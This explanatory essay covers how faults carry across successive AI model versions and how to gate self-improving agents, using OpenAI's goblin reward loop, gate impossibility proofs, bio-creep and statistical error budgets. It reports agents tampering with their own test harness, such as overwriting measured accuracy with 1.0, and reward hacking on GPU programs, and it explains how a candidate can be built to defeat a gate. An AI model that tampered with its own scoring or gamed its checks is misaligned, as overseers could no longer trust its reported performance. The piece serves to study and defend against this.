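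Answers to users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all goblin mentions, so goblins came up about 78 times as often per response as in other answers. OpenAI then checked the reward it had designed to encourage this personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem.

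OpenAI had applied this reward only when the model had instructions to be nerdy, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. OpenAI describes a feedback loop:

1. The reward favoured playful answers, and some of these mentioned goblins.
2. The model therefore mentioned goblins more often.
3. Some of the model's answers became examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers.
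4. Training on those examples strengthened the habit.

GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had started training it before finding the cause, and later found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data. Removing a faulty reward is not enough if outputs it influenced end up in the next model's training data, so OpenAI also had to filter the data.

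Mentioning a goblin does little harm, but a worse habit could spread in the same way without any single release looking bad. Suppose a habit appears in one answer in 10,000 and becomes 175% more common with each of three versions. It would end up in about one answer in 480, although no version would add more than 0.14 percentage points. OpenAI first investigated because of user complaints and a researcher's hunch, and no test score had pointed to a problem.

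### Why no automatic gate is perfect

A developer might respond to such cases by building a better automatic *gate*, a program that accepts or rejects each candidate. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that if candidates can be any program, no gate can have all three of these properties: it always reaches a decision, it is *reliable* (it never accepts a candidate that is not an improvement), and it is *complete* (it never rejects one that is).

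The proof uses a very simple true score. A program scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise it scores 0. Suppose the current version scores 0 and the developer has a perfect gate. Someone can then write a candidate that runs the gate on its own code and does the following:

- If the gate accepts the candidate, the candidate outputs 0. It is no better than the current version, so the gate was unreliable.
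- If the gate rejects the candidate, the candidate outputs 1. It is an improvement, so the gate was incomplete.

Either way, the gate fails. A standard theorem of computability lets a program refer to its own code in this way. The same argument works for any score that depends only on what a program does, as long as one achievable score is higher than another. A gate that makes random choices also fails, even if it is allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time. So does a gate that only has to find one improvement among many proposals.

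Keeping the gate secret makes it harder to write a candidate that defeats it, but such a candidate still exists. An agent can also learn to predict the gate's decisions from its past ones, or from any comments that came with them.

A gate can easily have just one of these properties, since it can be reliable by rejecting every candidate or complete by accepting every candidate. A more useful gate accepts a candidate only if there is a mathematical proof that it is better. This gate is reliable, but it rejects infinitely many real improvements.

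The result is about the worst case and doesn't show that ordinary gates often fail. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their proof techniques are classical and that the theorem about gates is close to Rice's theorem, an older result. The theorems also don't apply to a gate that consults a person, but this isn't evidence that people judge candidates well.

The guarantees return if the gate sets limits it can compute in advance. It can give each candidate a fixed number of computing steps, consider a fixed number of candidates, and run them all. The self-referring candidate no longer works, because running the gate would take it past its time limit. But the gate is now reliable only for the score candidates get within the limit, which is a proxy.

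### A score that rises while performance falls

Moser and colleagues show what can go wrong with that proxy over a series of updates. A benchmark has 2k tasks and counts a task as passed only if the program answers correctly within a time limit. The first version answers every task correctly but too slowly. Each update makes one more task fast and gets one more task wrong. With k = 5, the series looks like this:

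| Version | Fast and correct | Slow but correct | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In general, the measured score rises from 0 to k while the true score falls from 2k to k. The gate measures its score accurately, and nobody is trying to manipulate it. It accepts every update because the lost answers all took longer than the limit.

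A test with a longer time limit reveals the loss, with version 0 scoring 10 and version 5 scoring 5. Moser and colleagues therefore recommend a small fixed budget for routine decisions and an occasional re-test with a larger one. The re-test should include an early version, because version 5 is only one task worse than version 4. It also has to be frequent enough, because each update here loses one task and a developer who re-tests after every third update could lose three before noticing. Moser and colleagues leave open how fast the loss could grow if the agent adapted to the re-test schedule.

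Re-testing with a larger budget reveals only losses that show up with more time or more tasks. Giving GPT-4o longer to answer the same prompts would not have revealed its sycophancy, because no test measured it. The re-test should therefore also cover behaviour that the routine tests leave out.

### Agents that rewrite their own harness

Some agents now propose changes to their own harness and keep the versions that score best. They may be able to alter the code that runs, scores or records their tests. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, to look for *harness tampering* in published records from four such systems and from ScientistOne, a research system whose agents edit their task files but not their own harness. To explain the term, they give an example in which two lines in a large, mostly harmless change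 overwrite the measured accuracy with 1.0 before saving it.

| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Average findings carried by the final best agent |
|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | Not known |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 5.2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.3 |

In HyperAgents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, which ran for 80 to 100 iterations, some findings from the first ten iterations were still present in the final agent. A reviewer who looked only at the latest change would have missed them.

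These rates are uncertain because the real changes have no verified labels. In tests with planted edits, Luna found 74.9% of the tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of harmless edits. If it wrongly flagged ordinary edits at the same rate, an iteration with ten harmless edits would have about a 48% chance of at least one false finding. The true chance may be lower, because the planted harmless edits closely resembled tampering. The definition also covers incomplete or wrongly attributed records, whether or not they benefit the agent's score, so some findings may be ordinary bugs.

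*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao et al., 2026) reports a trend in the other direction. Its system, AIDE², proposed 99 rewrites of an AI research agent over eight days and ran the working ones on a fixed set of tasks, each with a fixed budget. The agent could see one score for its work on each task, but a rewrite replaced the current best version only if it did better on hidden data. The system accepted seven rewrites. Pooled over three runs, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current best on the visible score.

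The researchers then used much the same test as Zhao and colleagues to measure reward hacking on graphics-processor programs, which had played no part in the selection. They tested each agent on 38 combinations of a program and a model-training setup. A result counted as a hack if the program ran more than 2% faster on its own but either crashed during training or kept less than half of its speed-up there.

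| Agent | Rate of reward hacking | Combinations hacked, out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 55% | 21 |
| After step 47 | 39% | 15 |
| After step 85 | 32% | 12 |
| Agent built by people | 39% | 15 |

The fall from 21 to 12 is about two standard errors if the combinations are independent, but some may share a program or a training setup. The final agent leads the human-built one by only three combinations, which could easily be chance. The hacking rates also come from a single series of rewrites.

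Srikanth and colleagues caution that the rates don't show which rewrites reduced the hacking. A new standing instruction may have helped by telling the agent that hidden data would decide its score and that it should prefer robust solutions. A new rule for discounting suspiciously high scores is a less likely cause, because it never changed which solution the agent chose when the researchers replayed it on the held-out runs.

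Another rewrite repaired a scoring script that failed every test case whenever one failed. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the agent fixed the fault instead of exploiting it. But this means the agent could change code that affected its own grade, and the repair may have raised that grade without making the agent better at research.

The two studies measure different things, and the audit did not include AIDE². An agent can have questionable edits in its harness and still hack less on new tasks. Hidden grades may explain why hacking fell, but the researchers did not run the same process with visible grades for comparison.

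### Comparing with more than the predecessor

The choice of comparison matters as much as the choice of tests, as with the reviewer who accepted any single loss of up to 0.3. Medical regulators face the same problem with software that learns from new data. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied it in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They call it *bio-creep*, a term from drug trials, where quality can decline with every approval if each new drug only has to be "not much worse" than the last one approved.

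They simulated a diagnostic program with two measures, sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). A new version was acceptable if it was better on one measure and no more than 5 percentage points worse on the other. Each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the two measures took turns at getting worse. If a regulator approves every version, the changes add up as follows:

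| Version | Sensitivity, compared with the first version | Specificity, compared with the first version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.5 | +1.25 |
| 2 | −1.25 | −1.25 |
| 10 | −6.25 | −6.25 |
| 20 | −12.5 | −12.5 |

Every version is acceptable next to its predecessor. A comparison with the original would reject version 2, which is worse on both measures.

Comparing only with the original creates a different problem, because later gains can be lost. If the program had improved by 10 points on both measures since the original, a new version that lost 9 of them would still pass. The policies that controlled bio-creep in the simulations compared each candidate with every version approved so far, and approved beneficial changes almost as readily as the simpler policies did. A developer who can't run that many comparisons could compare each candidate with its predecessor, the original and the best version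 since.

Feng and colleagues assume that the patients stay much the same over time. If users or tasks change enough to alter the ranking of versions, old results are weak evidence of which version is better now.

### An error budget for the whole series

An accepted change may also have raised the score by luck, as in Hu and Tang's loops. *PACE* measures how often this happens when an agent keeps every change that raises its score on the same 40 questions. Even when one large real improvement was available, 30% to 42% of the accepted changes did not help. When no real improvement was available, the agent accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of them did not help.

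The remedy in *PACE* works like a series of bets. The program runs the current version and the candidate on the same questions and ignores questions that both get right or both get wrong. It starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 whenever only the candidate is right, and halves it whenever only the current version is right. It accepts the candidate once the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins. A candidate that is no better has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the developer looks at the results.

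The 5% limit applies to each candidate separately. If a developer tests 50 useless candidates, the chance of accepting at least one could be as high as 92%. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) instead sets one error budget for the whole series and gives each new change a smaller share of it. This limits the total risk however many changes follow, but the system may reject every change.

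*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines an error budget with a limit on collateral damage. Its rule accepts a candidate only if it changes little on tasks the current agent already does well, and if its gain on tasks the current agent fails exceeds the largest loss this limit allows, with a margin for measurement error.

For example, suppose the agent fails 20% of its tasks, and the rule allows its results on the other 80% to change by 3 points on average. The failed tasks must then add more than 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 points to the overall score, before any margin for error. If the error probabilities of all the decisions add up to at most 5%, then with 95% probability the total improvement is at least the sum of the gains guaranteed at each acceptance. A developer who plans 20 decisions could allow each one an error probability of 0.25%.

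These methods guard against chance gains but not against a flawed measure. In the chain of updates that trades slow correct answers for fast ones, each update really improves the measured score, so with enough tasks a statistical test would accept them all.

### A release procedure

Together, these cases and results suggest the following procedure:

1. Before the first release, choose a trusted version as the reference and keep it in working order. Write down how far any later version may fall below it, and below the best version since, on each measure.
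2. Keep the scoring code and test data out of the agent's reach. Review all the changes since the reference, because an old fault won't appear in the latest change.
3. Test the complete candidate, with all its changes combined, against its predecessor, the reference and the best version so far. If it fails, remove one change at a time to look for the cause. For ten changes this takes ten more tests, while testing every combination would take 1,024.
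4. Set one error budget for the whole series of decisions.
5. Ask experienced people to use the candidate without a checklist. If they report that something is wrong, hold the release until someone has investigated, even if every score has improved.
6. After every few versions, re-test the candidate and the reference with longer time limits, more tasks and tests of behaviour that the routine checks leave out.
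7. Release to a small group first, and be ready to restore the previous version. OpenAI's full rollback of the GPT-4o update took about 24 hours.
8. Before training the next version on outputs from this one, look for habits that have become more common since the reference.

Nobody has tested these steps together. Step 5 might have stopped the GPT-4o update, and step 8 might have kept the goblins out of GPT-5.5's training data, but these problems are easier to see in hindsight. Testers will also raise concerns about behaviour that turns out to be harmless, which can delay a release. A developer can limit the delay by finding a measurement that would settle each concern, as a sycophancy test would have done for GPT-4o.

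The total allowance works only if the tests are precise enough. Suppose the allowance is 2 points, and the candidate and the reference get different results on 10% of tasks. With 1,000 tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 1 point. To be 95% confident that the loss is below 2 points, the developer has to reject any candidate that scores more than about 0.4 points below the reference. This would reject a candidate exactly as good as the reference 36% of the time. With 4,000 tasks and the same confidence requirement, that falls to about 1%. The developer also needs some fresh tasks for each decision, since a reused test set gradually becomes a target for optimisation.

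As the system improves, the possible gains may become too small to confirm. In Cai and colleagues' rule, suppose the agent fails 10% of its tasks, the allowed change on the other tasks is 3 points, and the combined margin for measurement error is 5 points. The rule can't confirm any further improvement once the agent's average score reaches about 92%, even if better versions exist. Their second rule can confirm some improvements beyond that point because it measures each candidate's actual losses instead of assuming the largest loss allowed. More precise tests also help, but smaller gains require more testing to confirm.
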